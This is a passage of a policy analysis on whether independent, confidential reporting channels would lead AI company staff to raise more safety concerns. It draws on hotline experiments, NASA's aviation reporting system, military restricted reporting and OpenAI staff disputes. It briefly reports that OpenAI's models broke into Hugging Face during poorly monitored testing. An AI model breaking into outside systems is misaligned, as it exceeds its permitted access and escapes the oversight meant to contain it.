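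These figures are seriously limited for this purpose because all 30 people spoke up. They show which worries people overcame, and the worries that keep others silent may be different. Someone who is sure that nobody will act has little reason to report, so the sample could easily understate how much this belief matters. Beri and Baker acknowledge the problem and tried to reduce it by also looking at colleagues who stayed quiet, but they found too little information to publish.

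### Barriers a firewall could lower

Whistleblowers have good reason to fear being identified. In the same sample, 57–67% faced retaliation (the range reflects cases with unclear records), 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly, and 43–57% suffered damage to their careers. Famous cases like these probably involve more retaliation than ordinary ones, partly because a dismissal makes a better news story, so the figures probably overstate the risk to an ordinary engineer.

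Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later exposed. The low share is weak evidence of how many AI staff would want to be anonymous, because whistleblowers who stay anonymous rarely become well known. Beri and Baker also suspect that stress led some people to neglect their own protection.

AI staff have shown more interest in anonymity. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* lists 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and large technology companies disclosed concerns anonymously through journalists. AIWI defines these cases broadly and includes one about delays to data centre deals, which most people would call an ordinary leak. Still, the list suggests that some staff will talk about safety if they believe the listener will protect their names.

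One of the 16 cases shows why staff might not trust an employer to do the same. OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news articles containing leaks with internal communications, to find out which employees had seen the leaked information. The tool was reportedly aimed at press leaks, which OpenAI may have had good reasons to trace. But an engineer who knows about it could reasonably wonder whether someone would run her anonymous report through it. A firewall would have to forbid this as well as hide her network address.

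Dismissal may not be the main fear. One insider told AIWI that using the official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A court can examine a dismissal, but an engineer would struggle to prove that her manager left her off an important project because of a report. This is one of the better arguments for separating the reporting channel from the employer, since a manager who never learns of a report can't retaliate for it.

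Blacklisting is harder to assess because there is little evidence that AI companies refuse to hire people who raised concerns. Beri and Baker argue that AI is a tight-knit industry in which whistleblowers may sacrifice very lucrative careers, and news about a person probably travels quickly between companies. AIWI also describes six named whistleblowers from AI and large technology companies. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed. Three others founded organisations, and one still works for the company they reported. Six cases are too few to show whether employers avoid whistleblowers, and those who founded organisations may have done so by choice or as a last resort.

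### Barriers it could not lower

AIWI says the AI company employees it has spoken to suspect that reports would be ineffective. Recent events give them some grounds for this. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) says that two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. This account comes from a letter by members of Congress, who took it from *The New York Times*.

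A firewall would have made no difference to that exchange. The executives knew who was speaking and understood the warning, but apparently had other priorities. The warning also seems to have been sound. OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Detecting an attack in a replay is easier than detecting it live, but the result suggests that better monitoring might have given staff time to intervene.

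Doubts about executives seem fairly widespread. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. People who talk to reporters are probably unhappier than their colleagues, so her article can't show what share of staff agree. As evidence that they do act on safety, OpenAI cited new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more security work.

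The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) summarises interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. They often recognised ethical risks, but many lacked the authority, incentives and support to act on them. The study is not specific to companies building the most advanced models, where safety staff may have more influence. But if engineers lack authority over a release, reporting anonymously does not give it to them.

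People who get no response inside their organisation tend to go outside it. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% had gone outside by their final report. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes the same pattern from a journalist's experience: sources usually raise a concern informally more than once, then try an official channel, and approach the press only when that fails. A company that built a very private channel but ignored the concerns raised through it might therefore only delay a leak.

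#### Not knowing where to report

One insider told AIWI, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures", and added that it felt uncomfortable to ask. Many workers know just as little about their EAPs, but asking how to book counselling reveals less than asking how to report your employer. The simplest remedy is to tell all staff about the reporting channel regularly, so that nobody has to ask. Staff could also ask an outside adviser in confidence, but only if they knew the adviser existed.

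#### Doubt about the concern

At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The engineer who found the missing test is in a similar position, but a colleague who thinks a model is becoming dangerous is much less certain. Mills found that even insiders disagree. Some believe researchers can find a way to control the most advanced models, while others want companies to stop training new ones.

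Hiding the colleague's name would spare him embarrassment if he turned out to be wrong, which might be enough to make him report, but it would not help him work out whether he was right. Beri and Baker recommend that a government whistleblower office for AI include advisers who can help people judge whether they have reasonable cause to report. They also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks or insomnia. An EAP could help with those problems, but not with deciding whether a concern is justified.

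#### Loyalty

Evidence on loyalty is the weakest. Only two of the 30 whistleblowers clearly hesitated because they might harm their organisation, but the most loyal employees may never report, so such a sample would miss them. Loyalty could matter more at an AI company whose staff believe it is more careful than its rivals. An engineer who believes this might worry that her report will slow the company down and let a more reckless competitor get ahead, and guaranteed anonymity would not remove that worry.

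### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that AIWI puts at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

The news site Vox reported on the agreements that month. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would release former employees from the clauses, except where the promise not to disparage was mutual. AIWI repeats a claim from an online post that the agreements bound more than 500 people, of whom only five have publicly confirmed their release. The rest may also have been released, since most people have no reason to announce that a contract no longer applies to them.

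In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such disclosures, according to Transformer. It published its whistleblowing policy a few months later.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that prevent criticism over risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

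Seven people signed the letter by name, and only one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked at the company he was writing about. Four current OpenAI employees signed, all anonymously. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that the company already had its anonymous hotline, so the four could have used it before signing. They may have, but reports to the hotline went to OpenAI's own staff, while the letter asked for recipients outside management as well.

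A firewall would not have solved Kokotajlo's problem, because OpenAI knew who had refused to sign and the agreement restricted what he could say in public. No internal channel could have lifted that restriction, so OpenAI had to change the contract. A firewall might have mattered more for the four anonymous signatories. If an independent organisation had taken their concerns to the board, they would have had part of what they asked for without a public campaign, but they would have lost the influence that comes with publicity. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, cited press coverage of the insiders' warning when they wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which they could not have done if the warning had been confidential.

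### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in autumn 2026 is much harder to judge, because the two sides disagree about the reason. Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

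The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that the three had mishandled information "outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

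The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. On 8 October they published their own accounts and a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the reasons two of them say they were given. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and that IT had not removed it when she asked.

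Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by AIWI's founder and two others. His work included brokering a commitment between companies to ensure that AI reasoning can still be monitored. The joint letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

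According to later reporting, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Many people in security-conscious jobs use disappearing messages routinely, though an investigator might suspect that the researchers were hiding a leak. Constantin reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

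OpenAI has not published the evidence for its findings. Companies often have legal reasons to say little about former employees, so its silence doesn't show that the findings are wrong. The researchers have given more specific accounts, but they also have an interest in how the dispute is seen. Outsiders can't settle it from what the two sides have released.

A confidential reporting channel would probably not have saved their jobs. None of their accounts describes an anonymous report that OpenAI traced. They worked with outsiders under their own names, and Korbak could hardly have been METR's technical contact anonymously. A channel separate from OpenAI might still have helped by giving staff someone outside the company with whom they were clearly allowed to discuss confidential safety matters. That would have left OpenAI and its staff less room to disagree about what its procedures allowed,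 but it would not have affected the dispute over Wang's email access.

The dismissals could still discourage people who might use such a channel. The three say that current employees are now afraid to speak up, though they offer no figures. OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says the reasons included his discussions with outsiders about governments taking over the most advanced AI projects. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the allegations against Aschenbrenner trivial, though he relied largely on Aschenbrenner's account. Even if OpenAI was right both times, employees who can't see the evidence can't tell which conversations are safe.

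### When would a firewall produce more reports?

A simple model shows how a firewall could either encourage or discourage an engineer. Suppose she reports if

p × B > q × L

where p is the chance that her report changes something, B is how much she values that change, q is the chance that the company exposes and harms her, and L is what she would lose. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at an AI company.

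Suppose B is 10 and L is 12. Without a firewall, p is 0.4 and q is 0.3. The expected benefit (pB) is 4, slightly more than the expected loss (qL) of 3.6, so she reports. A firewall cuts q to 0.1, which reduces the expected loss to 1.2. It may also reduce p, for example because decision makers receive less detail or cannot question her directly.

| | p | q | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Difference |
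|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No firewall | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.6 | +0.4 |
| Firewall, with a moderate fall in p | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 | +1.3 |
| Firewall, with a large fall in p | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The firewall makes her more willing to report only if p stays above 0.16. If p falls to 0.25, reporting becomes clearly worthwhile. If p falls to 0.1, she stops reporting, even though she is a third as likely to be harmed.

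The extra reports would come from people who currently stay silent. A colleague with the same hopes but more unvested shares might have an L of 15. Without a firewall, his expected loss is 4.5 and his expected benefit is 4, so he says nothing. With the firewall and p at 0.25, the loss falls to 1.5 and the benefit to 2.5, so he reports. If p falls to 0.1 instead, he stays silent.

In the model, employees decide based on what they believe, whether or not they are right. If the October dismissals led the engineer to raise her estimate of q from 0.3 to 0.4, her expected loss would rise to 4.8 and she would stop reporting, even if OpenAI had fired the three for reasons unrelated to safety. Similarly, a firewall that cut the true q to 0.1 would not change her decision if she didn't believe in it.

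The model also leaves out some of the barriers. An engineer who has never heard of the channel can't weigh up whether to use it. Loyalty would count against reporting even if nobody found out, so p × B would have to exceed q × L plus a term for loyalty. With the firewall and p at 0.25, a loyalty term of more than 1.3 would be enough to keep an engineer quiet.

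## Has taking a reporting channel away from the employer raised reporting elsewhere?

Nobody appears to have tested whether AI staff report more when somebody outside the company takes their reports. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on fraud hotlines, studies of hotlines that companies already use, and confidential systems for pilots, railway workers and members of the US armed forces. An outside recipient seems to encourage people who have reason to distrust their employer to report, but it may discourage others. The largest of these systems, in aviation, also protects people from punishment, so it is hard to say how much of its success comes from its separation from employers.

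### Who should run the hotline?

Researchers usually study this by describing a fraud at an imaginary company and asking people how likely they would be to report it. Some participants read that the company runs the hotline, and others that an outside firm does. In *Whistleblowing systems*, a review of the research, Scherbarth and Behringer (2021) found four experiments that compared inside and outside recipients. Participants were more willing to report to outsiders in two of them and to insiders in the other two.

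The clearest support for separation comes from an experiment by Gao, Greenberg and Wong-On-Wing (2015), in which business undergraduates stood in for low-ranking employees. The students were more willing to report wrongdoing when an outside firm ran the channel. The experiment also varied whether other people knew about the wrongdoing. People are often less likely to act when someone else could (the bystander effect), and the outside channel weakened this effect. That could matter at an AI company where a whole team knows that nobody ran a required test and each engineer assumes a colleague will report it.

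Zhang, Pany and Reckers (2013) told evening MBA students how an imaginary company had handled an earlier report. An outside hotline could partly make up for a bad response to that report. It also made participants who were less inclined to take the initiative less reluctant to report. If this holds for AI companies, an outside channel would help most where staff believe that executives dismissed earlier warnings, and might add little where they trust the company.

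Kaplan, Pany and colleagues (2009) found the opposite in *An examination of the effects of procedural safeguards on intentions*. Their first experiment compared two anonymous hotlines, and participants were less willing to use the one with stronger safeguards, which included an outside operator. Surprised, the researchers ran a second experiment in which only the operator differed, and participants again preferred the hotline run by the company. Since both hotlines were anonymous, this is a fairly direct test of what separation adds once the reporter's name is hidden, and here it made people less willing to report.

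Janet Samuels, one of the researchers, later co-wrote *Are organizations hindering employee whistleblowing?* (Journal of Accountancy, 2014), which suggests a reason. According to the article, employees would rather report wrongdoing to their own organisation than to outsiders, and they see a hotline run by another firm as external even though it belongs to the company. The article recommends regularly telling staff that the outside hotline is the company's preferred route.

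Kaplan, Pope and Samuels (2011) compared auditors instead of hotlines and similarly found that participants were more willing to report fraud to an internal auditor than to an external one. The researchers thought employees might not know that external auditors have a professional duty of confidentiality.

| Experiment | Participants | Who participants were more willing to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, Greenberg and Wong-On-Wing (2015) | 369 business undergraduates | Outside channel |
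| Zhang, Pany and Reckers (2013) | 130 evening MBA students | Outside channel, if the company had handled an earlier report badly |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 91 evening MBA students | Inside hotline |
| Kaplan, Pope and Samuels (2011) | 207 evening MBA students | Internal auditor |

Differences between the participants may explain some of the disagreement. Gao's students were thinking about junior staff, who have little power and may fear retaliation more than damage to the company. Evening MBA students often have management jobs and may feel responsible for fixing a problem at the company. Engineers at AI companies are well paid and often own shares, so they could resemble the MBA students more. But this is a guess, and Scherbarth and Behringer conclude only that the findings are unclear. They give the direction of each result but not its size, so an AI company can't use their review to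 estimate how many silent employees an outside hotline would persuade to report.

All four experiments measured what students said they would do. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, points out that most whistleblowing research relies on stated intentions, and that using real employees doesn't solve this problem because they are still answering questions about an invented case. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 26 samples with 18,781 people and found that the factors associated with intending to report differ from those associated with actually reporting. A student risks nothing by ticking "very likely", while the engineer who found the missing test could lose her job and her unvested shares, so the experiments may well understate how much people value protection.

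The outside operators in the three hotline experiments also resemble the vendors that OpenAI and Anthropic already use, in that they take the report but the company deals with it. An external auditor can do more, at least with accounting fraud, by assessing the allegation and pressing managers for an answer, but participants in the fourth experiment still preferred the internal auditor.

### Does hiding the name help?

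Anonymity is the part of a firewall that AI companies already offer, but the evidence that it raises reporting is weak. Scherbarth and Behringer describe an experiment with 97 part-time MBA students in which an anonymous channel made no difference to their willingness to report. In another experiment, with 65 online MBA students, anonymity appeared to help only if an earlier report had ended badly. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that an outside hotline was most useful after the company had mishandled a report.

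The best evidence for anonymity comes from Johansson and Carey (2016), who studied 231 listed Australian companies and found that those with an anonymous channel detected more fraud. The relationship appeared in small firms but not in large ones. Companies that set up an anonymous channel may also look harder for fraud in other ways, so the finding should be applied cautiously to AI companies with small expert teams.

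Experts may prefer to talk to someone they know. In an experiment with 190 people who had audit experience, participants preferred raising a problem with a mentor or partner to using an anonymous hotline. Anonymity was not the only difference, since the first option offered a conversation with an experienced colleague and the second a form or a phone line. AI researchers, who also work in small teams and argue over technical judgements, might make the same choice. A researcher who only suspects that a model is becoming dangerous could find a knowledgeable listener more useful than anonymity.

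Anonymity can also make a report less effective. Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012) gave allegations to 84 audit executives, who found the anonymous ones significantly less credible. The Journal of Accountancy cites another study in which members of audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's accounts, were less willing to spend resources on anonymous reports. In the model of the engineer's decision, this lowers p, the chance that her report changes something. If a firewall hides her name, the company may therefore need another reason to believe her, such as an assessment by an outside expert who has questioned her and checked her account.

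### What happens when people use company hotlines?

In *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested whether hotlines work at all by sending four invented questions to each of nearly 250 large and medium-sized American companies. One asked whether a city council member could use the company's car park for a school. The others concerned a supervisor who wanted to hold back invoices, a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally, and an employee who was missing out on client work because they avoided alcohol for religious reasons.

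A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a broken link or an email address that bounced messages back. One supposedly anonymous email address accepted messages only from identifiable company accounts. At another company, an employee told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to phone him back and offer to take an anonymous report. The true share may be higher than a fifth, because 19 companies put their hotline details behind a login or otherwise prevented him from testing the hotline.

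Once a question got through, more than 90% of companies responded in good time. But 13% explicitly discouraged people from staying anonymous. This was more common among companies that a statistical model rated as likely to have weak financial controls, and among those with more recent regulatory violations.

The answers varied a lot. On the car park question, 46 companies gave a definite answer without asking for more information, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. Experienced compliance staff who can't agree about a car park are unlikely to agree about whether the evidence for a model's safety is good enough. Two companies treated the question about invoices as a matter for the local human resources department, though it might have involved accounting fraud. An AI company whose case managers don't understand model testing could make the same mistake with the engineer's report,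 regardless of who runs the reporting website.

Outside vendors ran more than 90% of the phone hotlines Soltes examined, and two vendors ran more than 90% of the web ones. The companies did most of the investigating themselves. By hiring a vendor, OpenAI and Anthropic are doing what large companies normally do. Because nearly all the hotlines had an outside operator, Soltes could not compare the number of reports made to internal and external hotlines.

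Surveys that ask about the whole programme find much less outsourcing. *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*, from the IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, reports that 41% of organisations administer their hotline entirely in-house and only 11% outsource all of its administration. The two results measure different things, since a company can pay a vendor to answer the phone and still run everything that happens next.

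#### How many reports should a company expect?

The name of a hotline may matter more than who runs it. The Journal of Accountancy cites research in which lines with names like "Hotline" or "Alert Line" received about four calls a year per 1,000 employees, while those with names like "Open Line" or "Help Line" received about 23. The names may not explain the difference, since friendlier companies may both choose friendlier names and get more calls. People also presumably call a help line with questions, not just accusations. But worried employees often start with a question, so a channel that accepts questions may reveal problems that would never reach one for formal complaints.

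At these rates, an AI company could learn little from its own figures. A channel for the 40 employees responsible for its most serious risks would get about one call every six years at four calls per 1,000 employees, and roughly one a year at 23 per 1,000. Even a channel for 3,000 staff would get only about 12 calls a year at the lower rate, and chance alone would push that figure to eight or below, or to 16 or above, in roughly three years out of ten. If the company introduced a firewall and calls rose from 12 to 16, it could not tell whether the firewall was responsible. Several AI companies would have to pool their figures for years to find out.

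#### Are more reports a good sign?

A company that receives more reports might have more problems, or might just hear about more of them. The researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tried to settle this with records from the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), they compare companies whose use of these systems differs by one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. The company with heavier use had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

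This supports the idea that reports let managers fix problems before they become lawsuits, but it doesn't prove it, because good managers could both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Companies with weaker governance used their systems less, as one would expect if management quality explained both. The data came from the vendor NAVEX, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The study therefore compares heavily and lightly used hotlines that all run on an outside platform, so it can't show what effect the outside platform has.

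An AI company's board should worry if its reporting channel receives no reports. Lawsuits would be a poor measure of the channel's success, because a company could skip a test on a dangerous model and not be sued for years, and the disasters that safety staff fear most are too rare to count.

### Why do pilots report to NASA?

American aviation has gone much further than hiring a vendor. Pilots who make a mistake can report it to NASA, which keeps their names from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that could suspend their licences.

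The system followed a crash in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. After the crash, accident investigators recommended a national system for reporting incidents, as *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) recounts.

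The FAA first tried to run the system itself. Its 1975 programme gave immunity from disciplinary action to pilots and air traffic controllers who reported promptly, according to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). The immunity did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless operations, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the pilots' union was sceptical and wanted a third party to process the reports. A promise of immunity is much less attractive when it comes from the agency that could punish you and would have your name and admission on file.

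The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA paper, explains that NASA was an independent research organisation with no power to regulate pilots or enforce rules against them. The reports would also help NASA's research into human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA. The rules named NASA as the recipient of reports rather than an unspecified third party. NASA's Linda Connell told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that this was important for trust. If the rules had not named NASA, the FAA could later have replaced it with a more compliant organisation.

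#### How NASA removes the name

A pilot describes what happened on a form and puts her name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone her to clarify it. They then date-stamp the strip and return it to her, so she has proof that she reported and NASA no longer has her name. They also remove identifying details from her account before adding it to a public database.

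According to the FAA, it may not ask NASA for information that would reveal who was involved, and NASA may not provide it. Washington State's law on employee assistance programmes also restricts both sides. California's SB 53 has no explicit ban of this kind.

According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, NASA does not check whether a report is true, but it still passes the information to authorities that can investigate. The analysts need only decide whether a report points to a hazard, such as a confusing chart or a badly placed runway sign, not who was at fault.

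NASA excludes accidents and criminal events from the system and its protection. If someone reports one anyway, NASA can refer it to the authorities before removing the reporter's name.

#### What the immunity adds

The immunity covers only the penalty. If the FAA learns about an incident from another source, such as radar records, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension if she reported to NASA within 10 days and the breach was unintentional. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report quickly, before they know whether anybody else noticed. According to AOPA, the FAA's James Dow fought a "significant bureaucratic battle" to make this incentive strong, so he evidently didn't expect confidentiality alone to be enough.

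According to *CALLBACK*, NASA's newsletter for the ASRS, the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It received about 3,000 a year in its early days and about 32,000 a year by 1997. The current rate of at least 120,000 a year is roughly forty times the early rate.

The firewall does not explain all of this growth. NASA has received the reports since 1976, and pilots have had some form of immunity throughout, so neither easily explains why reporting kept rising for decades afterwards. More likely reasons include more flights, online forms and airlines' own safety programmes, many of which send copies of their reports to NASA. Trust probably grew too, as pilots heard from colleagues who had reported and come to no harm. A new channel at an AI company would have no such record, so staff trust would depend heavily on how it handled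 its first few cases.

The change from the FAA's programme to NASA's is better evidence about separation, because pilots had immunity under both. The union's objections suggest that immunity without an independent recipient left many pilots unconvinced. Comparing report numbers before and after April 1976 would still be rough, because the first programme lasted only about a year and pilots were still learning about it. No equivalent change shows what would happen if pilots kept the separation but lost the immunity.

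Protection from punishment may increase reporting even without an outside recipient. In a workplace experiment with 118 participants at an American university, Stikeleather (2016) found that they reported significantly more misconduct when they were guaranteed full protection from any cost of reporting it. No AI company could offer a guarantee that complete, because it can't promise that a manager will never hold a grudge.

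#### Would the aviation model suit AI companies?

Most pilots who report to the ASRS were part of the event they describe, and many are reporting their own mistake. Immunity is valuable to them because they have broken a rule. An engineer who discovers that her team skipped a test may have done nothing wrong, so immunity from discipline would give her nothing she didn't already have. It could matter a lot to the colleague who forgot to run the test. A company that promised not to punish honest mistakes reported within 10 days might hear from him before she noticed.

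For AI staff, the promise of protection would also have to come from someone other than a regulator. Pilots mainly want protection from the FAA, which can commit to not penalising them. AI staff worry more about retaliation by current and future employers, and no regulator can easily prevent its subtler forms.

Another difference is the number of reports. NASA gets well over 300 a day, so it can spot a hazard when dozens of pilots describe the same confusing instruction, and it can leave any single report unverified. An AI company might receive one report about one model, and somebody has to decide whether that report is right before the release. NASA's method would work better for AI if many companies shared a system for reporting small failures, such as monitoring tools that broke or tests that gave misleading results. It would be less help to an engineer who wants to stop a particular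 launch next week.

NASA runs a similar system for American railways, C3RS, which collects reports of close calls. Britain's CIRAS, a confidential reporting service for staff across the rail industry that is independent of the train companies, is closer to what this engineer would need. It removes identifying details from a worker's concern, sends it to the company responsible and passes the reply back. CIRAS relies on confidentiality instead of immunity and seeks an answer about a specific hazard, so its results would be more relevant to AI companies than NASA's. But the number of people who contact it is not enough to show that separation raises reporting, because some would otherwise have told a manager, and others already had and were unhappy with the answer. A fair test would compare similar rail companies before and after they joined CIRAS.

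### Restricted reports in the US military

The US military's system for reporting sexual assault resembles both an EAP and a reporting channel. Since 2005, service members have been able to make a restricted report to a specialist coordinator, a victim advocate or certain health staff. Those who do so get medical care, counselling and an advocate, and can have a forensic examination to preserve evidence. Nobody opens an investigation, and commanders learn that an assault has occurred but not who reported it. An unrestricted report brings the same care but also notifies the command and starts a criminal investigation.

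A person who starts with a restricted report can convert it to an unrestricted one later, but nobody can make an unrestricted report private again. Starting with a restricted report lets them get help while they decide, and keeps the evidence in case they go ahead. An EAP caller who decided to report a problem at work would have to start again in a separate channel.

The Defense Department counted 1,700 reports in 2004, the last full year before restricted reporting began, and 2,947 in 2006. Of the 2006 reports, 670 stayed restricted and 2,277 were unrestricted, meaning they led to an investigation. So investigated reports also rose, by about a third, which is some evidence that the private option did not just draw people away from the formal one. But the military introduced new coordinators, training and publicity at the same time, and the number of assaults may also have changed. Total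 reports reached more than 8,000 a year in the early 2020s, after many other reforms.

In the 2014 fiscal year, service members made 1,840 restricted reports and converted 369 of them, or 20%, to unrestricted reports within the year. Whether that is a success depends on what the other 1,471 people would have done without a restricted option. If they would have told nobody, the system gave them care and lost no investigations. But if many would have made an unrestricted report, the military lost a chance to stop some of the attackers.

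In 2019 the military started the CATCH programme, which lets a person who has filed a restricted (confidential) report give investigators details of the suspect without giving their own name. If the details match another entry, the programme contacts the person, who can then decide whether to convert the report to an unrestricted one. Someone who doubted that one report would achieve anything might reconsider on learning of a second.

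An AI company could similarly let an engineer describe the missing test to an independent adviser first and decide later whether to tell the company. That would suit someone who is frightened or unsure, and the company would eventually hear some concerns it would otherwise have missed. But the military gives the choice to the person who was assaulted because they have the strongest claim to decide what happens next, whereas a dangerous model mostly threatens people other than the engineer. If AI staff went on to tell the company at the rate that military reports were converted in 2014, four in five of their concerns would stay with the adviser, and the company might release the model while an engineer was still deciding.

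## Why can a safety report not be kept as private as a counselling call?

A safety report has to reach somebody with authority over the model, and most of its other differences from a counselling call follow from that. What it says may reveal who wrote it or include company secrets. Hiding the writer's name can also weaken her case in court if the company punishes her anyway.

### Somebody has to act on the content

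The company may need to know very little of what an engineer reports. Someone outside the company could ask the executive in charge of a release to check whether the team ran a particular test, without passing on anything else the engineer said. The executive could then find the answer in the company's own records. British occupational health advisers already do something similar when they tell an employer that a worker needs lighter duties without giving the diagnosis.

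This works much less well for her colleague who thinks a model is becoming dangerous, because no record will show whether he is right. Executives would have to weigh his reasons, and anyone who has argued with him about the model may recognise them. If he left them out, his report would be too vague to be much use. OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate vague reports of misconduct.

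*California SB 53* (2025) also requires large developers to share anonymous reports with their officers and directors every quarter, so these companies couldn't adopt the EAP rule that the content stays with the provider.

### How the content gives the writer away

The pool of possible reporters is everyone who knew the facts in a report and so could have written it. Suppose six people knew that the team had skipped the test. A manager with no other information would give each of them a one in six chance, or 17%, of being the reporter. But one of the six had objected openly at a launch meeting, and the manager thinks she is five times as likely to have reported it as each of the others. If she has a weight of 5 and her five colleagues have a weight of 1 each, the total is 10, so he would put the chance that she reported it at 5/10, or 50%, even though nobody has given him a name.

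If n people knew the fact and one seems w times as likely to have reported it as each of the others, the suspicion of that person is w / (w + n − 1). The more specific the report, the smaller n usually is. The table keeps w at 5.

| What the report contains | People who knew | Suspicion of the open objector | Suspicion of each other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general statement that the team skipped a required test | 30 | 15% | 3% |
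| The name of the test | 6 | 50% | 10% |
| A remark from a small meeting about the test | 3 | 71% | 14% |

An EAP provider can hide a single case by merging a small team's figures into a larger department's. That isn't possible for a safety report, which has to describe a particular problem with a particular model.

The numbers in the table are invented, but managers do reason like this. In *Reich v. Hoy Shoe Company, Inc* (1994), the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit considered the dismissal of Anita Godsey, who worked for a sandal manufacturer. She had asked the plant's manager whether a chemical spray was safe, and later complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. The inspector who came refused to tell the company's president who had complained. According to the inspector, the president thought it was a woman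 who had raised similar complaints before. Three days later the company dismissed Godsey for lateness, although colleagues with similar or worse attendance kept their jobs.

Suspicion can also fall on the wrong person. If the engineer stays quiet at the launch meeting and then reports anonymously, while a colleague objects openly but never reports, the colleague gets the 50% and the engineer gets the 10%. The Eighth Circuit cites an earlier case in which an employer fired three people because it could not work out which of them had complained to OSHA.

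A manager can also try to find out who made a report by asking staff directly. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)*, a digest of whistleblower cases, describes a communications director at Lockheed Martin who told the head of human resources that a vice president was misusing company money. The head of human resources submitted an anonymous complaint on the director's behalf, but the vice president then questioned the director about who had made it. An appeals court upheld a finding that Lockheed had illegally forced the director out. Someone who has made a report must either lie or admit it when asked, while colleagues can truthfully deny it.

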